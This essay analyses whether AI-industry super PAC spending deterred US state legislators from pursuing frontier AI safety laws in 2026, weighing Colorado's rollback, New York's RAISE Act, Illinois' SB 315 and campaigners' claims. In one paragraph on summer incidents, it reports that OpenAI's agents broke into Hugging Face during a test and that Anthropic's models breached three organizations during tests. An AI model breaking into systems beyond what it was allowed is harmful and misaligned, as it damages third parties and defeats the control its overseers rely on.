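Colorado weakened its AI rules the most. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. The legislature first delayed the law in August 2025. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. Polis had said when he signed the original that he worried about its effect on innovation, so he needed little persuading to narrow it. Brennen describes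 a near total collapse of broad laws of this type in 2026.

The timing is more suggestive for New York's RAISE Act, which was narrowed a few weeks after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. But Governor Kathy Hochul modeled the changes on California's SB 53, and *The new frontier* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the result an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

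These accounts blame the White House, a lawsuit, a governor or ordinary business objections. None quotes a legislator who dropped or narrowed a bill because of super PAC money. The lack of such quotes is fairly weak evidence that this never happened, because few politicians would want to admit it, and reporters would have no failed bill to ask about if a legislator had decided not to file one.

### What sponsors and campaigners say

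Most of the legislators who have spoken about intimidation are those who kept pursuing AI legislation. Monique Priestley of Vermont felt less intimidated after joining Bores's private chat group, but she was talking about lobbyists rather than election spending. In 2025, 166 of her state's 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. The earlier estimate for Vermont suggests that an attack on her seat would cost very little, so her persistence is some evidence that spending threats don't deter legislators. But she may not be typical, because she already led on the subject and helps run a national task force on it.

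Bores told Axios that he founded the group because lobbyists were sometimes telling legislators in different states different things. Comparing notes could also help with the threat of election spending, since a legislator who hears that an attack is coming can ask eight others whether they have seen one, though this doesn't help legislators who were too worried to join.

On 3 September 2026, ten weeks after Bores lost his primary, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the frontier companies to agree among themselves on a limit to the pace of development, with outside verification. This demand, published in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), went well beyond anything they had enacted. The five signers were Bores, Gounardes, Didech, Edly-Allen and Scott Wiener.

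Bores's defeat hadn't silenced him or the other four, but they risked little by making the statement. They asked companies to act voluntarily, and none of the five committed to a new bill. Bores had no more elections that year, and Wiener was running for Congress with support from Public First, whose donors would have welcomed the statement.

Other claims come from paid advocates. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, published days after the New York primary, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one politicians didn't seem particularly afraid of. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws and reposted the article on its website. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". His network had just spent heavily on the losing side,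 and he needed its donors to give again.

Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has an interest too, since his members benefit if legislators stay nervous. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, was more critical of his own side. He wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, because Micah Lasher's support for a data center moratorium could harm the industry more.

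The article's most useful remark comes from an anonymous person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. If legislators believed this, the threat was much weaker from late June onward. AI bills in California, where the session ran until the end of August, would then have faced less of it than bills in states that finished in spring. The article quotes no undecided legislators on whether the fear had gone, though their opinions would matter most.

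### Other pressures in the same year

The effect of federal pressure is the hardest to separate from that of the super PACs, because both began at nearly the same time and pushed in the same direction. Trump's December order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on AI development for three years, according to Goodwin's *Congress State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). A state legislator could reasonably have decided that a frontier AI bill wasn't worth the work if Congress might soon override it.

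The AI incidents of that summer added pressure to pass AI laws. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Bores and the other sponsors cited such reports as the reason for their joint statement. Pritzker had signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the incidents can't explain the Illinois law. They may well have helped in California, where Newsom signed the audit bills and then issued a tougher order in September. If they did, the spending threat might have stopped legislators in a year without such incidents.

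Anger about data centers could also hide a fall in safety bills, because a legislator can satisfy voters who distrust AI by voting for limits on data centers. Brennen's separate count of data center laws rose only from 27 to 28, too little to support a large shift. But the 2026 laws were tougher. Many protect electricity customers or give states more oversight, while earlier state laws mostly gave data centers tax breaks.

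### Where deterrence could still be hidden

In 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, but only Illinois passed a full frontier law. Eight of the 14 chatbot laws came from states under full Republican control. Legislators afraid of election spending might have shifted to safer subjects in this way, but Trump's order explains the shift better. It had exempted child safety and data centers, the subjects that grew, and an AI super PAC would have had no obvious reason to make the same exceptions.

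Milder frontier bills would also suggest deterrence, but the evidence is mixed. Illinois' law is stricter than the two it copied, while California's new laws put no duty on developers and Connecticut kept only one provision. Deterrence should have been strongest in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, where Leading the Future first set up, yet two of those states passed the main AI safety laws of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the group presumably chose states where it expected bills it opposed.

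It is more worrying for advocates that OpenAI supported all three laws. The original RAISE Act passed over strong industry opposition in June 2025, before the super PACs existed. Since then, no state has enacted a frontier safety law that the leading developers jointly opposed. Legislators may have learned to introduce only what OpenAI would accept, or OpenAI may have seen that the bills would pass anyway and preferred to help write them. Politico notes that by June OpenAI had begun to support more aggressive safety measures in the states, and Carson claims that his network's pressure had driven OpenAI away from Leading the Future.

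The best measure would be how many legislators are willing to sponsor AI bills, but the available figures provide little evidence of that. Brennen reports that the share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 32 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, whom opponents are most likely to attack, the share fell from 11 to 7 percent. With about a hundred laws a year, that is a difference of roughly five laws, and the figures cover only bills that passed.

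A better test is whether sponsors refiled AI bills that failed in 2025. In 21 states, those bills did not carry over to 2026, so sponsors had to decide after the threats whether to file them again. If sponsors of frontier bills refiled less often than sponsors of chatbot bills in the same states, and gave no other reason, that would be evidence of fear. There are few enough frontier bills that a researcher could phone every sponsor.

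The question becomes more pressing in 2027 because several of the best-known sponsors are leaving. Wiener and Manny Rutinel are going to Congress, and Bores gave up his Assembly seat to run. Other conditions will favor new bills. Democrats won full control of six more states in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Trahan was reworking her federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, also expects more state AI bills (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). If few legislators lead frontier bills in such a favorable year, fear of being targeted by industry spending, as Bores was, will be a much more plausible reason than it was in 2026.
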